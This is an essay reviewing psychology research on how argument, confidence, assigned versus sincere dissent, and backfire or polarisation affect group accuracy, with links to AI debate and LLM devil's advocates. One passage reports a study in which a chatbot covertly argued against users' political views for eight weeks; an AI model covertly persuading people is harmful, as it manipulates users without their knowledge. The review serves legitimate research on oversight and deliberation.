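Right answers spread quickly in the classes that talked, including one where only 2 of 14 students had the right answer at first and another where 3 of 24 did. One class began discussing a puzzle that none of its students had solved, and it never found the answer. In the silent classes, right answers increased no faster than when the students were working alone. Some did improve on the bat-and-ball problem while working alone, since people can correct an answer simply by having more time to think about it.

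In a later experiment, Claidière and colleagues told people online how 50 earlier participants had supposedly answered the Paul and Linda puzzle. Some people were told that 45 had said yes, and others that only 5 had. None of the 59 people who began with the usual wrong answer and saw only these numbers changed their minds. This gives a rough neutral baseline, since a second chance to answer produced no corrections. It also shows that disagreement without an argument sometimes has no effect, even when almost everyone disagrees. When the researchers added an argument for each answer, 62% of people with the wrong answer corrected it if the majority was supposedly right, and 47% if the majority was supposedly wrong. The experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was real.

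The experimenters' authority had more influence. When they told people only that the answer was yes, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and 78% did when they added the proof. In a separate experiment with the same puzzle, about 50% accepted a complete proof from another participant. People who deferred to the experimenters often didn't understand the answer. Of these, 7 of 22 could give a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of 40 who had also seen the proof. Claidière and colleagues conclude that argument seems necessary and sufficient for such beliefs to spread, because people who had only deferred could not convince others. Deference still worked quite well for a person's own accuracy, but only because the experimenters were telling the truth. Nobody tested how many people would give up a right answer if the experimenters endorsed a wrong one.

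A good explanation can teach people without a discussion. Trouche and colleagues had French ten-year-olds discuss three arithmetic puzzles in groups or hear the experimenter explain them. On new versions of the puzzles, 55% to 57% of the children who had heard the explanation succeeded, compared with 23% to 39% of those who had discussed the puzzles. Much of this gap arose because many groups had no member with the right answer. Children who had encountered the right answer in their group did about as well as those who had heard the explanation. Both sets of children had encountered an argument against any mistake they had made, but only those in groups could have had a classmate arguing with them. The children seem to have benefited from hearing a sound explanation, whether or not it came from an opponent.

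People can also improve their performance without arguing. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions and found that people learned just as much. They attribute this to pooled information and the payoffs, which gave people feedback on their choices. Supervisors who don't know the right answer would usually lack that kind of feedback.

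### Whether confidence does the persuading

People with right answers tend to be more confident, so groups might reach the right answer by following the most confident member. Some earlier evidence supports this. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident member's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 cases where it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were the only member of their group with the right answer sometimes kept quiet about it if they were unsure. A debate would avoid this problem because each debater has to defend an answer.

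Printed arguments changed many answers even though readers had no speaker's confidence to go on. Readers who were confident in their own wrong answers also switched. In the main online experiment, 35% of people with the usual wrong answer chose the highest point on the confidence scale, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about". Of the more confident half, 42% switched to the right answer, compared with 36% of the less confident half. People who thought they had especially good reasons were also more likely to switch than those who were less sure of their reasons (46% against 30%). Trouche and colleagues suspect that the proof is short enough for people to see its force before they start thinking of objections. If so, longer proofs may not work as well.

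Confidence did not determine the outcome of the student discussions either. In 4 of the 11 groups with a solver, the most confident member had a wrong answer, but the solver still prevailed. In 15 of the ten-year-olds' discussions of two of the puzzles, at least one child had found the right answer, and that answer won in 14 of them. One of these puzzles asks how long four birds take to fly around a mountain if three birds take 30 minutes.

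The third puzzle was a version of the horse-trading problem about a stamp collector. Of the 13 groups in which at least one child had solved it, only 8 settled on the right answer. Knowing which child was right predicted the group's answer no better than knowing which was most confident. The children who had solved the puzzle could add and subtract the payments correctly, but they may not have been able to explain why buying the stamp back at a higher price isn't a loss. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment with undergraduates in which the usual wrong answer fell from 46% to 12% when the collector traded two different objects instead of the same one twice.

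Confidence matters more when nobody can demonstrate the answer. In *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) showed groups of three people brief sequences of coloured disks and asked which of two coins had produced them. Weighting each member's vote by their confidence gave the same accuracy as a real discussion.

### When a proof is hard to recognise

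Some problems have an answer that logicians can prove but most people struggle to demonstrate. Working out a hidden rule from examples is hard in a similar way, because a counterexample can refute a proposed rule but no number of examples can prove it. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on rule-finding problems. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible rules, but only as well as the second best at finding correct ones. Opposition may therefore be more reliable for eliminating bad answers than for finding good ones.

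Syllogisms are a harder test than the Paul and Linda puzzle. In one example, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who didn't act. In the first of two studies by Massolo and colleagues, 119 Argentinian students judged syllogisms alone and 120 judged them in groups. The groups did better on valid syllogisms, with 81% right against 68%, but worse on invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, with about 50% right against 61%. The statistical test treated members of the same group as independent, although they had agreed on their answers, so the second difference is less certain than it seems. A follow-up with 115 other students found a smaller difference in the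 same direction, which could be due to chance.

To show that a syllogism is invalid, someone has to imagine a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Massolo and colleagues suggest that when everyone in a group believes the conclusion, members look for cases that fit it, and that several people are more likely than one to find such a case. A group that agrees has nobody to supply the opposing argument. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* found that majority votes on syllogisms of this kind became less accurate as more people were added, unless the researchers first selected people who did well on puzzles like the bat and ball.

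"Truth wins" did not hold for the syllogisms either. Massolo and Traversi report in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* that when only one member of a group had judged a factual syllogism correctly beforehand, the group got it right 27% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so some of these lone members had probably guessed and had no proof to offer the group.

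They then gave 111 students syllogisms with the same logical forms but conclusions for or against abortion. Overall accuracy rose from 67% alone to 77% in groups. But it fell from 77% to 65% on invalid arguments for conclusions the students disagreed with, and was 61% when they answered alone again afterwards. The majority's initial view also predicted the groups' answers better than "truth wins" did. Since 92% of the students supported abortion rights, many groups had no member with the opposing view, so the study cannot show how well more evenly divided groups would have done.

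## Sincere dissent and assigned opposition in group decisions

When a puzzle has a provable answer, a group member who has the proof can usually persuade the others. Committees often face a harder problem, because the evidence for the best choice is split among the members and nobody has enough to make the case alone. Psychologists have used tasks like this to test whether disagreement helps a group in which everyone starts out wrong. They have also compared people who really hold an opposing view with people told to argue for one, as AI debaters usually are.

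### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, a group's members together have all the information they need to identify the best option, but none of them can identify it alone. Everyone knows certain facts, each member also knows some that the others don't, and the shared facts favour the wrong option. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first experiment of this kind in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) recounts that 83% of the groups in that experiment chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when the researchers divided it among the members.

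Groups tend to fail at these tasks because they often settle on whichever option most members already prefer, without exchanging much information. When they do exchange information, they mostly discuss what everyone already knows, partly because more people can mention a shared fact than a private one. People also tend to repeat facts that support their own preference. To solve a hidden profile, someone has to bring up a fact that nobody else knows and that probably counts against their own choice.

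Even a complete exchange of information may not lead a group to the right answer. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then had them read a record of a discussion that included all the information. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. People seem to accept facts that suit their preference and examine the others more critically. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this bias, but here it keeps people from correcting a wrong answer.

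Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the best option. In some of their four-person groups, they gave two members information that favoured one wrong option and the other two information that favoured another. Just 12% of these groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups in which all four members had information favouring the same wrong option. But according to a later calculation, members' actual preferences matched those the information was meant to produce in at most 15 of the 57 groups, so the experiment was a weak test of disagreement.

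### Disagreement when everyone is wrong

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their preferences first and forming the groups afterwards. Students in Munich acted as a committee choosing one of four candidates to pilot long-distance flights. Each member saw four good points and two bad ones about each of the three weaker candidates, and three good points and three bad ones about the best candidate. Together, the members knew six bad points about each weaker candidate, and seven good points and three bad ones about the best. In preliminary tests, 87% of people given all the information chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of those given one member's share.

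The students studied their information for 25 minutes, named their preferred candidate and handed the information back. They then had to agree on a choice from memory in groups of three. They knew that one candidate was clearly the best, and all three members entered a prize draw if their group chose correctly, so they had the shared incentive that Mercier considers necessary for good discussion. The researchers analysed 135 groups.

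| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

The second row is surprising because nobody in those groups favoured the right candidate, so disagreement must have helped in some way other than giving the right answer a supporter. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The difference between 7% and 26% has a p-value of 0.044, and if one more of the agreeing groups had found the right candidate, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The evidence that a dissenter who favours the right candidate helps is much stronger (p = 0.001). It made no difference whether the group split two to one or all three members preferred different candidates.

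Videos of the discussions suggest that disagreement helped by making groups discuss the candidates more fully. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Of the groups that agreed, one exchanged preferences and stopped, and four never mentioned any facts about the best candidate. Groups that disagreed also repeated private and unwelcome facts at rates closer to those for other facts. How much a group discussed the best candidate statistically accounted for the effect of disagreement on its decision. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not control how long groups talked, and other experiments have produced fuller discussions without better decisions.

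The grouping was only partly random. The experimenters put students with the same preference together whenever they could, because such groups would otherwise have been rare, and they couldn't control who would favour the best candidate. Students who favoured that candidate on partial information may have been better judges or had different priorities, so the 62% could partly reflect these differences. This matters less for the comparison between the first two rows, since the three weaker candidates were about equally popular.

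The 62% success rate is high given that the right answer had only one supporter, who could not prove it. Groups that simply followed the majority, or chose each candidate in proportion to its support, would have picked the right one at most a third of the time. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think members put the proof together during the discussion, which makes the result look more like "truth wins". But the decision had to be unanimous, so in the other 16 groups a member who had started with the right answer went along with a wrong one. By contrast, nobody who had solved the Paul and Linda puzzle gave up the answer after reading an opposing argument. People are evidently easier to talk out of a right answer when they have only part of the evidence for it.

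### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

The disagreement in Munich was sincere. When everyone agrees, which is when opposition is most needed, organisations can still appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured view.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that dissent from a minority makes people consider more possibilities, even if the dissenter is mistaken. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), she and her colleagues compared sincere dissent with a devil's advocate and with no dissent. According to the abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?*, people who faced sincere dissent had a greater proportion of original thoughts, considered the opposite position more and changed their opinions more. The devil's advocate led people to think of further reasons for their initial view.

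*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with a devil's advocate whose real opinion was unknown, known to differ from the assigned position, or known to match it. All three versions of the advocate led to fewer or poorer solutions than the sincere minority did. Suspected insincerity alone can't explain this difference, because in the third version the advocate believed what she was arguing and the others knew it. People may discount an argument when they know that someone was told to make it.

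Assigned advocates may also argue less well than sincere dissenters. *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract in Business Standard from a book on group decisions, points out that they have little to gain by pressing the attack and often let supporters of the consensus refute them. An opponent rewarded for winning would have less of this problem.

Neither of Nemeth's experiments measured accuracy. Original thoughts and more good solutions help when a group needs ideas, but a group can think of many options and still choose the wrong one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) has the same limitation. It reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The experiment tested whether groups sought information mainly in favour of the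 option they preferred, and real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which makes sense because people who feel sure of a choice have little reason to look for evidence against it.

Sincere and assigned opposition can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Three-person groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. The tendency fell in groups that both disagreed and used a devil's advocate. An advocate might give real dissenters an opening to speak, though the experiment doesn't establish that. A lower tendency to persist also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, since staying with a losing investment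 is sometimes reasonable.

### What management researchers compared

Management researchers view assigned opposition more favourably. They have studied devil's advocacy alongside dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason introduced in 1969. In dialectical inquiry, a group considers two conflicting plans based on opposite assumptions, whereas a devil's advocate criticises one plan and need not offer another. Debate between two AI systems with rival answers resembles dialectical inquiry, while an AI critic's role is closer to devil's advocacy.

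Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) counts 52 studies of structured conflict techniques in fifty years. The experiments generally favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The difference may have to do with leadership, which played a part in the organisations studied but not in the experiments, where most participants were students.

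These findings conflict less with Nemeth's than they seem to, because the researchers used different baselines. In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger and colleagues compared both techniques with groups that tried to reach a consensus. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review covered research on whether the techniques improve decisions, which usually compared them with advice from an unchallenged expert. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also describe the earlier gains as improvements over "nonconflictual, expert-based approaches". That baseline resembles consultancy in AI research. Nemeth mainly compared assigned opposition with sincere dissent, so assigned opposition could easily be worse than sincere dissent and still better than no opposition.

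| Study | Assigned opposition compared with | Outcome | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues | A sincere minority | Quantity and quality of solutions | Sincere minority |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Real disagreement | Balance in seeking information | Real disagreement |
| Schweiger and colleagues | Seeking consensus | Quality of recommendations | Assigned opposition |
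| Schwenk's review | Mainly unchallenged expert advice | Quality of decisions | Assigned opposition, in general |

The bolstering result is harder to reconcile with the management studies. If a devil's advocate mainly makes people find more reasons for what they already think, their decisions should not improve. The kind of task may matter, because people drawing up a business plan can fix parts of it in response to criticism, whereas someone with an opinion on a yes-or-no question either keeps it or gives it up.

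In most of the management experiments, group members also all had the same information. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, point out that the techniques may therefore have helped each person better use what they already knew, without helping the group combine its members' knowledge. Studies have found similar benefits for individuals who read a devil's advocate's written criticism.

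Greitemeyer and colleagues tested whether assigned opposition helps people pool information, using hidden profiles with three options. Each member argued for each option in turn. The rotation kept people from becoming attached to a side and gave them a chance to mention every fact they knew. Someone who only defended option B would have had no reason to mention its flaws. Over four tasks, these groups mentioned more common and more private information than groups that talked freely, and the amount of private information rose with practice. However, their decisions did not significantly improve with practice. This fits the earlier finding that people can hear all the facts and still miss the best option.

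*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found a clearer benefit. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal friction. Waddell and colleagues caution that the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to find.

The effect also seems to depend on who uses the technique. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) had 25 groups work on an open-ended planning task using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. The devil's advocacy groups took longer but identified better assumptions. But those whose members scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue from several angles, made poorer recommendations than the other groups, and their members participated less equally.

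### Arguing with real opponents

John Stuart Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them. Iordanou and Kuhn (2020), in *Contemplating the Opposition*, looked for evidence of this among 131 pupils aged 10 and 11 in southern Europe. The pupils considered whether their country should produce electricity from gas or solar power. Over eight sessions, pairs of pupils exchanged messages with other pairs, who always held the opposite view in some classes and the same view in the rest. All the pupils saw the same 24 pieces of information and were preparing for a class debate, so even those who talked only to allies had to think about the other side's arguments.

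Iordanou and Kuhn counted the points in the pupils' essays that used evidence to support or weaken a claim. The share of pupils who made at least one such point rose from 68% to 94% among those who had faced opponents, and stayed at about 62% among those who had not. The difference in improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), and the number of such points per essay did not differ reliably. About 62% of the pupils in both conditions used evidence against the other side.

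Talking to opponents seems to have had more effect on how pupils treated their own position. Sixteen pupils who had talked to opponents admitted a weakness in their own side or a strength in the other, compared with four who had talked to allies. The researchers repeated the exercise a year later with 44 of the pupils and a new topic, genetically modified food. This time 53% of those who talked to opponents admitted a weakness in their own position, compared with fewer than 10% of the others.

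These results favor opposition, but the experiment doesn't show whether the opponents' sincerity mattered. It compared pupils who faced sincere opponents with pupils who worked with allies, and no pupils faced someone who only pretended to disagree. The instructions also differed, since some pupils tried to convince the other pair while the rest planned arguments together. Iordanou and Kuhn assigned whole classes to the two conditions, and there were only six classes, so differences between classes could explain some of the results. An essay that admits a weakness is also more balanced, but it may not reach a better conclusion.

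### Permission to criticise

A group can encourage criticism without assigning anyone a side. Brainstorming instructions traditionally forbid criticism because people may keep quiet if they fear being judged. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, tested the opposite instruction in the United States and France. In the American experiment, 52 groups of women had 20 minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion around San Francisco. Some groups were told not to criticize, some were told to "debate and even criticize each other's ideas", and some got no advice about how to proceed.

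Groups told to criticise produced significantly more ideas than groups given no advice. But they didn't differ significantly from groups forbidden to criticise, either during the discussion or in the new ideas members wrote down afterwards. Nemeth and colleagues conclude from the results in both countries that the instruction to debate was generally better. The American results more clearly support the modest claim that inviting criticism does not stop people from contributing. They also suggest that some of the benefit came from encouragement to speak freely and come up with many solutions, which both sets of instructions included.

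### Language models as devil's advocates

People who play devil's advocate risk being disliked, and they often struggle to argue for something they don't believe. A language model can play the role instead, so that no group member takes that risk. Chiang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with groups making predictions about risk. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reports that the model improved the groups' decisions under some conditions.

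In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of help on a hidden profile. In their online experiment, 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. After each message, a language model judged whether the group would benefit from a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's advocate's objection. It was more likely to object when members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. The model did not know the candidates' qualities or which one was best. It wrote to the whole group in one condition and to members privately in another.

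Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate. In each of the two conditions with the model, 26 of 46 did (57%). This is a large improvement, but its size is very uncertain. With the two conditions combined, the odds of success were 2.7 times as high with the model as without it (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.6).

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from opposition, because nearly all participants received a summary and most also received an objection. Every group also started with some basis for sincere disagreement, since each member's information favoured a different candidate. One member's information therefore favoured the right candidate, as in the Munich groups that did best. The model may have aided sincere disagreement rather than replaced it.

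A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, and their members sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last member to agree, which is not what a devil's advocate is supposed to do. There was also some evidence that groups with the model shared information better. Groups that the model addressed together revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it.

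A larger experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), found no such gain from a model that encouraged people to share information. In it, 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had a language model or a person as facilitator, some got a single message asking them to share information, and the rest had no help. The model got people to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly affected the final decision. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their model succeeded because it also addressed information overload and premature agreement. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the task and the model.

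In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member. In one condition, a language model raised its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In another, the junior member could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. When it also passed on junior members' objections, those members participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

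That experiment measured people's participation and experience, so it doesn't show whether the groups decided better. An earlier study with a similar set-up, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), reports mixed reactions from junior members. One felt less alone in disagreeing, while another thought the model wasn't worth the effort if the decision came out the same.

Han and Martelaro's experiment included something close to a neutral prompt, which most studies of devil's advocates lack. They asked 45 design students, each working alone, to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work, others read step-by-step guidance on thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and the rest received objections from a language model playing those people. Students who received the guidance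 or the objections reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than those who only reviewed their work. The objections led students to generate and discard more ideas than the guidance did, but the guidance got students to reconsider their designs without anyone arguing against them.

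## When opposing arguments entrench error

An opposing argument can leave people more firmly wrong. Accounts of this effect often fail to distinguish four results. Someone who hears an argument against her answer may not change her view. She may move further from the opposing view, which researchers call backfire or backlash. She may keep her answer but feel surer of it. Or an argument for a false answer may persuade her. The fourth result raises the corruption rate, while the first three, in which she keeps her answer, reduce accuracy only if that answer was wrong.

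### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The idea that contrary evidence backfires owes a lot to the 1979 death-penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford students, choosing people with firm and consistent opinions. The participants rated two studies, one for deterrence and one against. For each study, they read a card with the result, then a description of the methods with criticisms. After each step, they reported how much their attitude had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

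| Reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result in favour of deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result against deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Study in favour, after details and criticisms | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Study against, after details and criticisms | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After seeing only the results, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. But once the students had read the details, supporters said that even the study against deterrence had made them more favourable, and opponents said that even the study in favour had made them less so. Overall, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable and opponents 1.7 points less. Psychologists use the term attitude polarisation when two sides' views move further apart in response to the same evidence.

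These figures are people's own accounts of how their views changed, which may not match how they actually changed. A student who strongly supports the death penalty might use the question to restate that support rather than report a change. In four later studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation in reported change on capital punishment. But Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that no replication has found polarisation by comparing people's ratings before and after the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that people do shift from a moderate view to an extreme one, but infrequently. They distinguish this shift from people with no clear opinion forming one. Their data also suggest that thinking about the issue alone has as much effect as reading new evidence.

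The experiment also lacked a comparison group, because everyone read both studies. Guess and Coppock repeated it online with 118 people and got the same pattern. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points against. But Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people to read different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. When they compared these groups, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they had read, whichever way the researchers measured the change. So the original result can be reproduced, but it isn't good evidence that opposing arguments backfire.

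### The search for backfire

A better-controlled experiment did find backfire. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians and organisations on the other side. The final sample was 691 Democrats and 529 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week, according to Salon's *Exposure to opposing views on Twitter might actually increase polarization* (2018). Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, though this could be due to chance.

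The experiment is a poor guide to the effect of arguing with someone about a particular answer, because nobody replied to the users' own reasons. The accounts also reposted messages from political elites, who tend to be more polarised than ordinary voters. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that the researchers thought messages from ordinary people might have been better received. A month of posts by the other party's politicians may remind people of who they dislike without giving them a reason to reconsider anything.

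Other studies have looked for backfire and seldom found it. Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments, two with online workers and one with a nationally representative sample, and found no backfire even in conditions that should have favoured it. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections of false political claims on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and no correction reliably backfired. An influential earlier study found that white Americans became more favourable to the death penalty when told that it disproportionately affects African Americans. In *Revisiting white backlash*, Butler, Nyhan and colleagues tried twice to reproduce this result and failed both times.

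A good opposing argument usually weakens even firm and unusual beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A language model then argued against it. In the second of two experiments, with 903 people, average belief in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 0–100 scale. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the model about something else. Belief fell even among those who had been most convinced.

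Most of these people still believed the theory afterwards. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something else. If we count crossing the midpoint as correcting a wrong answer, fewer than a quarter corrected theirs, despite a large average shift in belief.

### When people do not move

People who resist an opposing argument have often thought about it carefully. In two experiments, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them to be weaker. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this extra scrutiny. But people who scrutinize an argument only to find replies may end up with more reasons for their own answer than they started with, as happened in Nemeth's experiment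 with a devil's advocate.

Repeating opposing arguments for weeks doesn't necessarily overcome this resistance. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, they correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

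The difference does not show that people are easier to persuade when they know someone is trying. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so it may have made far fewer arguments, and its users were thinking about something else when it made them. The result suggests only that opposition does little if people never really pay attention to it. A judge in an AI debate is closer to the people in the open conversation, because she has to read arguments about the question to judge it.

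Even when opposing arguments change people's attitudes, the change often fades. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted participants again in September 2026 and found that the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Most experiments on opposing feedback measure the reasoner's answer immediately, so they may overstate how many corrections last.

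### Talking with people who agree

Supportive feedback can entrench errors too. Group polarisation is the tendency of a group to leave a discussion with a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned towards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought the evidence strong enough to call it a law. Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, reply that it happens mostly when members agree at the start. The views of members who disagree tend to move closer together.

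Mercier and Landemore attribute both patterns to myside bias. Members of a like-minded group find somewhat different reasons for their shared view, so everyone hears new reasons that nobody has much motive to check, and they all leave with a stronger opinion. Members of a divided group are just as biased, but each side checks the reasons that the other side would have accepted unchecked.

Mercier and Landemore cite a 2003 study by Hansen in which participants received new information about a political issue. When they discussed it with family and friends, they mainly learned facts that supported their own position. At a weekend meeting with people who held other views, they learned more of the facts that supported the other side.

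This is evidence that support makes people hold a view more strongly, but not that it makes them less accurate. Most studies of group polarisation concern attitudes with no agreed right answer, and a group that is right has good reason to become surer as it finds more evidence. Mercier and Landemore cite one study that measured accuracy, in which groups of three estimated how many Americans die of various causes. The groups' estimates were more accurate than those their members had made alone, and most accurate when the members had disagreed most beforehand.

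Group discussions also combine supportive arguments with the knowledge that other people agree, so chatbots allow a cleaner comparison of support and opposition. Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers had over 2,300 people talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine, arguments for the other candidate moved Trump supporters by almost four points out of 100 and Harris supporters by more than two. The magazine also reports that chatbots strengthened voters' attitudes when they argued for the voters' own candidate, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes this effect as small. These reports can both be true, since people who already strongly support a candidate have little room to move further.

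Mercier and Landemore suggest taking a vote before a discussion and skipping the discussion if everyone agrees. That would avoid polarisation, but it would also leave any shared mistake uncorrected. Their other suggestion, adding a devil's advocate, gives the group a chance of finding the mistake.

### When most people share the wrong answer

Discussion can strengthen a common mistake even when the group doesn't agree at the start. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Asher Koriat (2015) had 80 students answer true-or-false geography questions alone, then in pairs, then alone again. The questions included some that most people get wrong, such as whether Lima is west of Miami. Lima is slightly east of Miami, but people tend to picture South America directly below North America.

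| Share of right answers | Alone | In pairs | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions most people got right | 79% | 89% | 83% |
| Questions most people got wrong | 34% | 21% | 26% |

Discussion made the students more accurate on the easy questions and less accurate on the misleading ones, and part of each change remained when they answered alone again. It also made them more confident on both kinds of question. When a pair settled on a wrong answer to a misleading question, its members' average confidence rose from 80% to 84%.

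In a second task, 80 other students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and half the drawings were misleading. Pairs who agreed talked for less than six seconds on average, yet their confidence rose from 75% to 83%. They had little time for the unchecked arguments that Mercier and Landemore describe, so learning that someone else agrees seems to be enough to make people more confident.

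In the same task, pairs of students who agreed always kept their answer, so only pairs who disagreed could gain or lose accuracy. There were two possible answers, so one member of each disagreeing pair had to be right. If the pairs had settled their disagreements by tossing a coin, they would have been as accurate, on average, as their members were alone. On the misleading drawings, they were significantly less accurate than that. The student with the right answer must therefore have given way more than half the time, even though the disagreement was sincere and the two were trying to reach the right answer together.

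Koriat attributes this to people drawing on a common stock of clues. On most questions, the clues favour the right answer, so people who pool them do better. On misleading questions, each person is likely to contribute another reason for the wrong answer. People with the wrong answer also tend to be more confident on such questions, but this explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Across the two tasks, simply adopting the more confident student's answer would have lowered accuracy on misleading questions from 34% to 31%. Real discussion lowered it further, apparently because the students exchanged arguments.

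Students who had solved the Paul and Linda puzzle usually won over their groups because they could prove their answer. Koriat's students had no measuring device to settle the question about the lines. Without a way to check answers, a group has only opinions to compare, and the wrong one may have more plausible reasons behind it.

Koriat expects misleading questions to be fairly rare outside the laboratory, and they may be. His experiments deliberately included many of them, and discussion barely changed accuracy across all the questions in both tasks, from 61% alone to 62% in pairs. Even if misleading questions are rare, a supervisor can't tell which ones they are, because confidence rises on those as well.

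### Arguing to win and arguing to agree

Opposition may do more harm when people are trying to win. In *Arguing to Agree* (2015), Mark Felton, Amanda Crowell and Tina Liu had people discuss capital punishment, either to persuade their partner or to reach a consensus, and then write essays defending their own opinions. Those who had sought consensus were more likely to mention points against their position, reconcile those points with it, and use claims their partner had introduced. The researchers warn teachers against relying too heavily on persuasion.

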